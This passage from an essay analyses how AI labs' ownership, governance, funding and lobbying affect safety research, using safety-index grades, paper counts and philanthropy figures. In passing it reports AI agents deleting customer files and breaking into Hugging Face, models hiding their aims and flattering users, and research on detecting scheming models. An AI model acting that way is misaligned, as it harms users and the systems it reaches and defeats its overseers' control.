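A lab's financial reason to fix a fault depends largely on whether its customers notice the harm. A business whose files an AI agent deletes will complain and may switch supplier. The victim of a cyberattack by someone else's AI agent isn't a customer, so they can't put the same pressure on the lab. A model that hid its aims might satisfy customers for years. Flattery is even harder for the market to correct, because some users notice it and object while others enjoy it and come back.

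A Stanford psychiatrist who helped compare OpenAI's GPT-5 with GPT-4o found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but some users thought it cold. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is the clearest sign that competition can work against a safety improvement, although OpenAI could have met the goal by improving features without reducing safety.

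OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests. Fortune (2026) estimates that about 100,000 people still used it every day. If each of them paid $20 a month and all of them left, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year, which is very little for a company of its size. The choice had been harder in August 2025, when OpenAI first tried to remove the model and brought it back in response to protests.

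## Do labs with profitable parents do more safety research?

Labs with rich parents don't consistently do the most safety research, which suggests that a shortage of money isn't the main reason labs neglect safety. Google DeepMind publishes nearly as much as Anthropic, but Meta publishes far less, and the best available count includes no safety papers from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. The priorities of the people in charge seem to explain these differences better than the source of the money, though ownership still matters because owners usually decide who is in charge.

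### What the labs disclose

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades nine AI companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

| Lab | Who can pay for it | Safety staff | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Published safety framework | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
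| Anthropic | Customers and investors | Teams named, no numbers | 46 | Yes | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Customers and investors | Teams named, no numbers | 28 | Yes | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | No numbers | 40 | Yes | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Its own advertising business | Teams named, no numbers | 9 | Yes | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | SpaceX, since February 2026 | No survey response | 0 | Yes | F (0.65) |

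The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France, all scored D- or lower. The index leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Safe Superintelligence because the institute chose companies mainly by how their models ranked in April 2026. Microsoft and Amazon are two of the richest parents, and there are no comparable figures for their safety work.

The institute asked every company how many full-time technical employees worked on each of its safety teams. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on product safety. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects without giving their sizes. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security in November, which shows that a lab can move many people quickly, but it has not given a total either.

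A profitable parent may not have spare cash. Alphabet and Amazon earn large profits, but both have been using up cash to build data centres. SpaceX bought xAI entirely with shares, valuing it at about $250 billion, so the purchase brought the lab no money. The deal gave xAI a rich parent only if SpaceX's other businesses earn enough to cover the lab's costs. Those businesses include selling compute to Anthropic, under a contract worth up to $15 billion a year.

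### Counting safety papers

The institute counts research that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm, such as studying a model's internal workings or testing it for dangerous abilities. It excludes work on making models more capable, papers on hallucination, and the model cards that labs publish with new releases.

| Safety papers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
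| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

In 2023, Google DeepMind published more safety papers than Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Anthropic moved ahead in 2025 and leads DeepMind by 46 papers to 40 over the whole period, but if both labs published at the same average rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. The gap between either of them and Meta is far too large to be due to chance.

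A paper count is a crude measure. It gives a short note the same weight as a year-long project, leaves out unpublished work, and doesn't adjust for the size of the lab. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the labs' safety practices, compiled the list of papers up to July 2025, and the institute extended it, so small changes from 2025 to 2026 may reflect different judgements about what to include.

A shortage of money can't have limited Google DeepMind's safety research in 2024. If each of its 11 papers that year had cost $5 million, an invented figure, the total of $55 million would have been about 0.06% of Alphabet's net profit. Google could easily have paid for ten times as much research. It is more plausible that good researchers or chips were scarce, or that management wanted them for something else.

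### The promise of 20% of compute

Compute would be a better measure of safety effort than papers, since safety experiments on large models need the same chips as a lab's other projects. None of the index's 37 indicators measures how much compute labs use for safety.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its secured compute to superalignment, meaning research on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. That is four times the share that labs start with in Gan's model of the AI race.

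The value of such a promise depends on what the percentage refers to. If a lab promises 20% of only the compute it has secured by that date, and its total compute then doubles every year, the promised amount is 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. The lab could keep its promise while safety research shrank to a small part of its work. A promise of 20% of each year's chip-hours would grow with the lab's compute, and an outside auditor could check it against the lab's usage records.

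None of the teams that OpenAI listed in 2026 has superalignment in its name. Several work on related problems, including automating alignment research, overseeing and controlling models, and detecting models that scheme against their developers. The list doesn't include figures for their staff or compute, so we can't tell from it whether this work has grown or shrunk since 2023. The institute records a series of resignations from OpenAI over safety, and disputes over contract terms that stopped former employees from criticising the company or let it take back their equity. These led to a campaign in June 2024 for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks.

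### Rich and poor labs weakened the same promises

A safety framework sets out what a company will do if tests show that a model has dangerous abilities. Five of the nine companies have published one. The labs' finances should matter most for a promise to pause, which is the most expensive promise a framework can contain, because Alphabet could afford a pause much more easily than OpenAI could.

The labs nevertheless moved toward weaker commitments to pause. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework said that the company would pause deployment or development if its safeguards weren't ready. The second said that its response "may involve" doing so, and the third has no such commitment. Meta's framework used to require the company to stop developing a model that reached the critical level of risk, but now calls for it to "develop with mitigations". OpenAI still says it would halt work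 on a model that reached its own critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026.

If money were the main obstacle, Google DeepMind, with its profitable parent, should have kept its safety pledge the longest. Fear of rivals fits the pattern better, and OpenAI and Anthropic mention rivals in their revised rules. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the changes as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting replacement.

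Google DeepMind told the institute it had fully implemented its framework. Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI said its work was still in progress. These answers are hard to compare because a framework with fewer or weaker commitments is easier to implement fully.

### How far to trust the grades

For the index, the institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a 35-question survey. It gave the evidence to seven outside experts in AI research and governance, who graded each company in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Not every expert graded every domain, and they could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. A company's domain score is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain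 scores.

The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one place and a C in another. The C is consistent with how it graded Anthropic, which received a C+ because its score of 2.66 was just short of a B-. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is likewise just short of the 2.3 points that a C+ is worth.

A more serious problem is that the index partly measures openness. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, which had a 1 in 126 probability of happening by chance. Perhaps careful companies are also more willing to answer, but the experts have less to credit when a company doesn't answer. xAI didn't respond, for the first time since the index began, and fell to seventh after ranking fourth in the previous edition (Fortune, 2025).

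The index also reflects the institute's own views. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants the grades to create reputational pressure, because competition may reward profits over safety. That aim is reasonable, but it means the index is not a neutral measurement.

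The governance domain complicates a comparison by ownership because labs get credit there for legal structures that put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have such structures and Google DeepMind doesn't, so ownership directly affects the grade. Leaving that domain out and converting the other letter grades into points gives Anthropic about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 2.0 and Meta 1.0. The order stays the same, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind are then almost level.

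Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ in existential safety, the domain closest to long-horizon safety research. Google DeepMind got a D and everyone else an F. The experts found no explicit strategy at any company for controlling AI systems more capable than people. By their standards, the gaps between the leading labs are small compared with how far all of them fall short.

Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an outside comparison, found that safeguards against dangerous misuse held up in models from Anthropic and OpenAI but failed in models from Google and xAI.

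### Ownership or management?

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba Cloud belong to larger companies and have an average score of 1.21. The other five companies average 1.32, if DeepSeek counts as independent. This difference is tiny compared with the range of scores within each group, which is 0.65 to 2.01 for the first and 0.33 to 2.66 for the second.

The case for independence looks stronger among the five American-owned labs, where Anthropic and OpenAI rank first and second. But five labs are too few to settle the question, since these two would take the top two places one time in ten even if ownership made no difference.

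The labs' individual histories are more informative. xAI was independent until February 2026 and had no papers in the count before or after SpaceX bought it. Mistral and DeepSeek have none either, so independence alone doesn't produce safety research. Google DeepMind and Meta can both draw on large advertising businesses, but one has published more than four times as many safety papers as the other.

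Anthropic describes itself as having begun as a safety research lab, and its safety research output almost tripled between 2023 and 2025 as the company grew. OpenAI's revenue also grew, but it published 9 safety papers in 2025, down from 12 in 2024. A drop of three could easily be chance, but more revenue still doesn't seem to lead to more safety research unless someone at the lab wants it to.

A lab that can't afford large experiments probably can't do some kinds of safety research, however much its managers care about it. All of the leading American labs have enough money for such experiments, and at that point their managers' priorities seem to matter more than additional money.

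### How each kind of lab could lose its safety research

A rich parent can keep paying for safety research when investors lose interest in AI. Judging by the paper counts, Google would save almost no money by cutting it. But the chips used for safety experiments could instead train Gemini or serve a paying cloud customer such as Anthropic. A parent can therefore redirect a lab away from safety research during a boom, even if it isn't short of money.

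The parent's other interests can also change what the lab works on. Google DeepMind is legally part of Google and has no separate duty to the public. The institute notes complaints of retaliation there and employee dissent over military contracts. One AI engineer has told a British employment tribunal that Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

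Independence doesn't reliably prevent such a change of direction. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use. However, Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. Giving up revenue on principle like this is easier when a lab has no parent company with its own contracts to protect.

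An independent lab's weakness is that it must keep its investors. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the decision last, because the company needed the employees and investors who objected.

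Anthropic depends on new money much less than OpenAI does. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its stock market listing and a concurrent private share sale. That would bring its reserves close to $250 billion, so its investors can't pressure it by threatening to withhold money any time soon.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

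Anthropic has several legal protections against investors who want faster growth. The simplest is its status as a public benefit corporation. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng (*Anthropic上市在即*, 2026), this status shields directors from shareholder lawsuits when they put AI safety ahead of share value.

Benefit corporation status lets directors put safety first but doesn't require them to. A company can also give up the status, as xAI quietly did in May 2024 after becoming a benefit corporation in April 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI was still describing itself as a benefit corporation in court in May 2025.

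Anthropic's main protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, presents it as a way to make sure that a very powerful technology develops safely. The trust holds a special share that carries no right to profits but generally lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors.

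The company's seven founders control the other three seats. They jointly hold a different special share, which has 50.1% of the votes on most matters but also pays nothing. Any four founders can decide how to use those votes. If no four agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes.

A founder's share of the votes normally falls each time the company sells new stock, which is a common problem for companies that need a great deal of money. Anthropic avoids this by fixing its founders' share at 50.1%, which they would keep even if the company doubled the number of shares it sells to the public. Its employees have shares that vote only on a few matters, and most of its strategic business partners hold shares with no vote.

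Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the arrangement with those at other founder-led companies and at the New York Times. The comparison with Zuckerberg's Meta shows that founder control is limited as a safety measure, because it protects whatever the founders want, and Meta's D+ suggests that they may not want safety.

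The trust has four of the seven board seats, but its control over one of them is limited. When the trust nominates a director for this designated seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees. The other six seats are split evenly between the trust and the founders, so the trust can't be sure of installing or removing the director who would give it a majority. This is probably what Mowshowitz means when he says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

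In October one of the trust's seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive could break a tied board vote before the stock market listing. If that rule survived the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the trust is supposed to be able to restrain, would decide any vote that split three to three.

The trust's strength also depends on an agreement that Anthropic has not published. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, though the terms were unclear. Anthropic has confirmed that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement, and says the required majority rises as the trust's power grows. loops found nothing in the company's pre-listing charter that would let stockholders override the trust, and infers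 that any such rule must be in the unpublished agreement.

The founders' 50.1% may now help protect the trust. If the agreement counts the founders' votes, ordinary shareholders can't reach a majority without them. But those votes would also make it easier for the founders to abolish the trust if they turned against it.

Accounts differ on whether the trust can stop a particular decision, such as a model release. The Future of Life Institute says the trust must be notified of actions that could significantly change the company. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can halt some company decisions. Without such a veto, trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the board would then have to overrule Amodei. That might be fast enough to change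 the company's strategy over a year, but not to stop a launch planned for next week.

In October the trustees were a global health expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, a national security specialist and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. He also expects it to take control once enough of the founders have left, so the choice of trustees could become much more important.

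### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI?

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and a non-profit still controls it. In December 2024 the company proposed to end that control and turn its business into a public benefit corporation. Critics argued that this would be illegal and asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. In May 2025 the non-profit dropped the plan to cede control. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, that October, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it.

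The Foundation also has a safety and security committee that oversees the whole company's practices. The committee sits above management, so on paper the Foundation can overrule OpenAI's leaders. Those leaders can in turn override the advice of the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

The Foundation has a much larger financial interest in OpenAI's success than Anthropic's trustees have in Anthropic's. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose $13 billion on paper, about half of the $25 billion it has committed to its charitable work. Its directors might still choose the delay, but they would have to weigh it against what else they could fund with that money.

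| Lab | Who can overrule its managers | Main limit or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A board with four directors chosen by the trust and three by the founders | A board committee and employees can block the trust's choice for one seat; stockholders may be able to change the trust |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | It owns a large stake in the company; employees and investors forced the reversal of the board's 2023 decision |
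| Google DeepMind | Google | It is unclear whether any internal body can stop a release without executives' agreement |
| Meta | Meta's leadership | The safety framework gives the board no specific power over releases |
| xAI | SpaceX | The safety framework names no oversight body |

The governance structures at Anthropic and OpenAI are stronger than anything the parent-owned labs have published, but neither is publicly known to have stopped a profitable release against management's wishes yet. The closest test was the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman, which failed even though OpenAI had far fewer investors then than it has now. Anthropic's training delay in November did not test whether its trust can overrule management, because Amodei announced the delay himself.

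## Who pays for safety research outside the companies?

Private donors pay for most AI safety work at non-profits and universities. In 2026, donors, companies and the British and American AI institutes will put roughly $1.6–2.1 billion into safety work outside the labs. About half or more of that will come from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, whose share equals about two days of Nvidia's operating profit.

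### Adding up the money

| Source | Estimate for 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $1.5–1.9 billion | Plans and commitments of 13 funders, including training, policy work and some double counting |
| UK and US government institutes | about $100 million | Latest known budgets, from 2024 and 2025 |
| Company grants | $50–100 million | Mostly free compute from Nvidia |

The philanthropy figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list of donors. Its entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of AI safety grants by November 1. It also includes $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, but that figure is based on a target Longview has since removed from its website. Leaving out the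 OpenAI Foundation and keeping Longview at its 2025 level of $60 million lowers the 2026 total to about $1.5 billion.

Researchers will spend less than this in 2026, because many of the grants cover several years. For example, Coefficient's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, covers two years. Some of the money pays for courses, offices and policy groups, so even less goes to long-horizon safety research.

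The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a budget of about £66 million (nearly $90 million) and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, under its earlier name. In November 2026, Anthropic moved about as many technical employees to safety and security as the UK institute had in 2025.

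*A genealogy of AI safety* found that government funding, counting research agencies and institutes in several countries, overtook philanthropy around 2023. Philanthropy has probably moved ahead again, because Coefficient's yearly commitments have grown about sixfold since 2024. The table leaves out other governments, such as Canada's and Australia's, so the true public total is higher.

### Why the largest profits produce few grants

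A company's profit belongs to its shareholders, so whether any of it funds safety research depends largely on their interests. Many of Nvidia's shares belong to index funds, which invest in hundreds of companies for pension savers and other small investors. A fund manager can't give away clients' dividends, and a saver who earns an extra $50 from Nvidia has no particular reason to spend it on AI safety.

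A lab can create fortunes without making any profit, because investors pay for the large profits they expect later. Anthropic's seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, worth $140 billion at the listing price of $83, even though the company made an operating loss in the quarter before the listing.

But scattered ownership is only part of the explanation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, could pay for the whole field himself if he wanted to. He owned between 3% and 4% of the company in 2025. Nvidia first reached a value of $4 trillion that July, and at that value a 3.5% stake is worth $140 billion, as much as the Anthropic founders' shares combined.

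Large grants for safety research require both a concentrated fortune and an owner who cares about the subject. Some of Anthropic's founders were interested in philanthropy long before they were rich. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, recounts that Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, as doctoral students, spent a car ride discussing which charitable causes could do the most good.

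### The established donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest source of grants for AI safety. Most of its money comes from the social media fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Other donors provided more than $200 million of the more than $1 billion for all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

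Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. It is moving quickly partly because its staff think AI could transform the world within a few years, and partly because they expect a wave of new donations and want research groups to be large enough to use the money well.

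Coefficient's largest grant for AI safety, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. That is almost twice the institute's yearly budget, though Resolution will presumably spend it over several years. Coefficient can also move faster than most governments. It first discussed funding an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety, then approved $10 million for it 12 days later.

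More money wouldn't immediately buy proportionally more research. Coefficient says that its impact is limited mainly by staff time, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. It encourages grantees to ask for salaries high enough to attract top talent and for larger compute budgets, so some of its grant money becomes revenue for the upstream firms that supply compute.

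The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Most of them aim to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Tallinn's priorities include restrictions that labs might dislike, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. SFF recommended $34.3 million of grants in 2025 and $63.1 million in its main round of 2026. Tallinn's part of the 2026 round was $34.1 million, so almost all the growth came from the second funder, Moskovitz. The field has more grantmakers than before, but several depend on the same few people.

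This dependence may lessen if lab staff become major donors. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been involved for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from donors new to the field.

### Promises backed by lab shares

The possible new money is far larger than anything donors have given so far. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion in May. She put the charitable assets of the Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at roughly $370 billion. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion. If a hypothetical 5% of that went to safety research, it would be about $1.9 billion a year, as much as the highest estimate for all philanthropy in the field in 2026.

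Most of this money is still a promise.

| Source | Stated size | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion commitment | Nearly $200 million paid by late September, for all causes |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion of shares | No timetable for giving |
| Anthropic staff pledges and company match | about $70 billion of shares | Most staff can't sell or give the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
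| Anthropic founders | $112 billion of shares at the listing price | Pledges not legally binding; restrictions on selling last up to a year |

The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion is for health research and what it calls AI resilience, meaning reducing the risks of AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would give the money away. The foundation's first grants, described in its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, were not for safety research. They were $40.5 million to 208 American community groups and a further $9.5 million to organisations that use AI for public benefit.

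The Foundation also plans to invest at least $1 billion over a year across its programmes. According to an Inside Philanthropy report cited by Manifund, the Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements by late September. These agreements count towards the goal even before the money is paid out. In June the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million for its AI resilience programme, which includes independent testing of models and basic safety research, but also protection against biological threats and cyberattacks.

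OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange yet, so the Foundation can't turn its stake into cash as easily as Anthropic's shareholders will eventually be able to. It can still sell shares to private investors, and it made its first grants without waiting for a listing.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave its donors' shares a public price, but most donors can't use their shares yet. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels for donating shares. The company put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund. About half its staff take part in a separate programme, in which the company matches the shares they pledge at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. The founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, but the prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

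Little of this has to go to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value. The paper's examples of uses for the fund are large donations to traditional non-profits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers affected by AI. Staff may care more about safety, but nobody has published how they intend to divide their donations between causes. Many could also put their shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no yearly payout requirement, so the money might not reach researchers for years.

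Anthropic's founders could give away nearly all their shares without losing control of the company. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that each founder keeps a say over the founders' 50.1% of the votes as long as they hold at least 2% of the shares they had at the listing. Giving shares away would leave them with less to gain personally from a high share price, which might make it easier for them to accept a costly delay.

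### What chipmakers and cloud companies give

Nvidia funds some safety research outside the company. In October 2026 it promised compute worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), researchers will receive computing capacity from UK cloud companies rather than grant payments. The commitment averages $50 million a year, which is about what Nvidia makes in operating profit in an hour and a half.

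Free compute can be very useful to academics, who can rarely afford experiments on large models. But it doesn't pay salaries, and it may encourage researchers to choose projects that need a lot of chips.

The hyperscalers' known contributions are smaller. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services helped fund the UK institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, charities and others. Manifund found no breakdown of how much each funder gave. Google DeepMind and Google's charitable arm joined three other funders in offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of AI systems that interact with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million in 2023 but has made no new grants in 2026 and seems to be winding the fund down.

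The hyperscalers probably give such small sums because their managers see little business reason to pay for research that would benefit everyone, including competitors. Their need for cash to build data centres can't explain it, since a $50 million grant would be about 0.02% of the $220 billion that Amazon plans to spend on buildings and equipment this year.

### When a critic's budget depends on a lab

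After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in outside researchers from Redwood Research and METR. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Coefficient had awarded Redwood the $36m grant in November 2025.

TNW argues that outside scrutiny of AI labs is coming to depend on the labs' share prices, because the next large donors will be people who own those shares. A crash in share prices could reduce safety budgets just when a lab is short of cash and more tempted to skip precautions.

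Suppose a donor has $10 billion, including $8 billion in one lab's shares. The donor gives away 10% of the total each year, but has already promised half of the first year's amount to health charities. A fifth of whatever remains goes to safety research. The lab's share price then falls by 50%.

| | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Lab shares | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| Other assets | $2 billion | $2 billion |
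| Yearly giving | $1 billion | $600 million |
| Already promised to health charities | $500 million | $500 million |
| Available for new grants | $500 million | $100 million |
| Safety research | $100 million | $20 million |

The donor's wealth falls by 40%, but grants for safety fall by 80%, because the health charities have first claim on the money. If the donor had already exchanged half of the lab shares for unrelated investments, safety grants would fall only to $60 million. Promising safety groups money several years ahead would also protect them, but someone else would then bear the loss.

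When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, many AI safety groups suddenly lost money they were expecting, because the FTX owners' charitable fund had become an important source of grants. Anthropic's shares are also volatile. Each $1 move in the share price changes the value of the Public Benefit Fund by $847 million, more than all the philanthropy that Manifund counted for 2025.

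The same donor also has a conflict of interest. If an outside investigation lowered the lab's share price by 10%, the donor would lose $800 million, eight times what they give to safety research each year. A research group may avoid a project it thinks will upset its main funder, even if the funder never threatens anyone. Donors who plan to give everything away would lose no personal wealth, but they would still have less for the causes they care about.

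Coefficient and Tallinn also have personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the organisation that became Coefficient, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. These ties don't show that either funder has protected the company, but they give outsiders a reason to ask for evidence that neither has.

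Donors have adopted safeguards against conflicts of interest. Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson said. They have not named the non-profit, so outsiders can't check whether it supports the same causes as Coefficient. By default, Coefficient and the couple's foundation donate any shares they receive from investing in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in the policies they fund. This is a fairly strong protection, though the malaria charity still benefits when those companies do well.

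The Astralis Foundation is stricter and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. No single donor provides most of its budget. It planned to raise around $100 million in 2026, so refusing this money doesn't seem to prevent it from operating on a fairly large scale. But if every safety group refused money from lab employees, the field would lose many of its most likely donors.

Anthropic says the Public Benefit Fund will not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. This pledge limits the fund's influence over politics more than its influence over research. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so an evaluator that took its money would depend on the company it might have to criticise. Anthropic can also spend on politics from other accounts, and it has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

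In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defends philanthropy's role by arguing that governments will move more slowly and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He also says that the British and American institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and he rejects the idea that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation".

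Berger's defence is convincing for now. The Redwood grant came from a funder whose money is overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune, so TNW's example doesn't show that scrutiny already depends on the share prices of OpenAI or Anthropic. That fortune isn't entirely neutral, though, because Facebook's parent, Meta, is a frontier lab. The investigators' independence was also at risk because OpenAI invited them and controlled their access.

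The risk will increase if lab shares replace the Facebook fortune as the main source of grants. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* warns that forecasts of the coming donations depend on the value of two potentially volatile companies. Research groups could prepare by asking for several years' money up front, while share prices are high, and keeping it in cash. Government institutes would also help, because their budgets don't automatically fall with a lab's share price. But those budgets would need to grow several times over to replace even Coefficient's contribution.

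## How far do chipmakers' profits shape compute policy?

Chipmakers spend little of their profit on safety research, but they have a strong interest in the rules about who can buy their chips. These rules matter for safety because they affect how much compute Chinese labs have, and therefore how long American labs think they can slow down without losing their lead. Nvidia has fought the rules mainly to keep selling to China. In 2025 the White House gave it much of what it asked for. By December 2026 Congress was close to tightening the rules, even though Nvidia's quarterly operating profit had more than doubled in a year. This suggests that higher profits don't directly give chipmakers more influence over policy.

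### What Nvidia spends on lobbying

Issue One, a non-profit that works to reduce the influence of money in politics, puts Nvidia's federal lobbying at $640,000 in 2024 and $4.95 million in 2025. The company had spent $6.19 million since December 2022, and only about $600,000 of that came before 2024. At its latest rate, Nvidia earns $4.95 million of operating profit in about eight minutes.

The hyperscalers spend far more on lobbying. This table combines Issue One's count with Bloomberg's, as given in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The two counts differ on Alphabet.

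| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million |
| Amazon | $17.9 million |
| Alphabet | $13.1 million or $16.6 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million |

Some published figures for Nvidia are higher. CBS News gave a total of $10.5 million, but Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not find the source of $3.7 million of it.

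The independent labs have caught up with Nvidia in lobbying spending, though the ranking may depend on what is counted. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two labs spent a record $3.17 million combined in the second quarter of 2026, and that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) reports that the three companies spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second. That implies a second-quarter total of roughly $6.1 million, which leaves about $3 million for Nvidia after subtracting the labs' $3.17 million. Anthropic could have spent more than that only if OpenAI had spent almost nothing, so one count probably includes something the other leaves out, such as fees to outside lobbying firms.

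Safety groups' spending is hard to compare with companies' because much of it goes on research, public education and advertising, which lobbying disclosures don't cover. Anthropic's $40 million donation to Public First Action is eight times what Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating when he told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

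### Money in the 2026 elections

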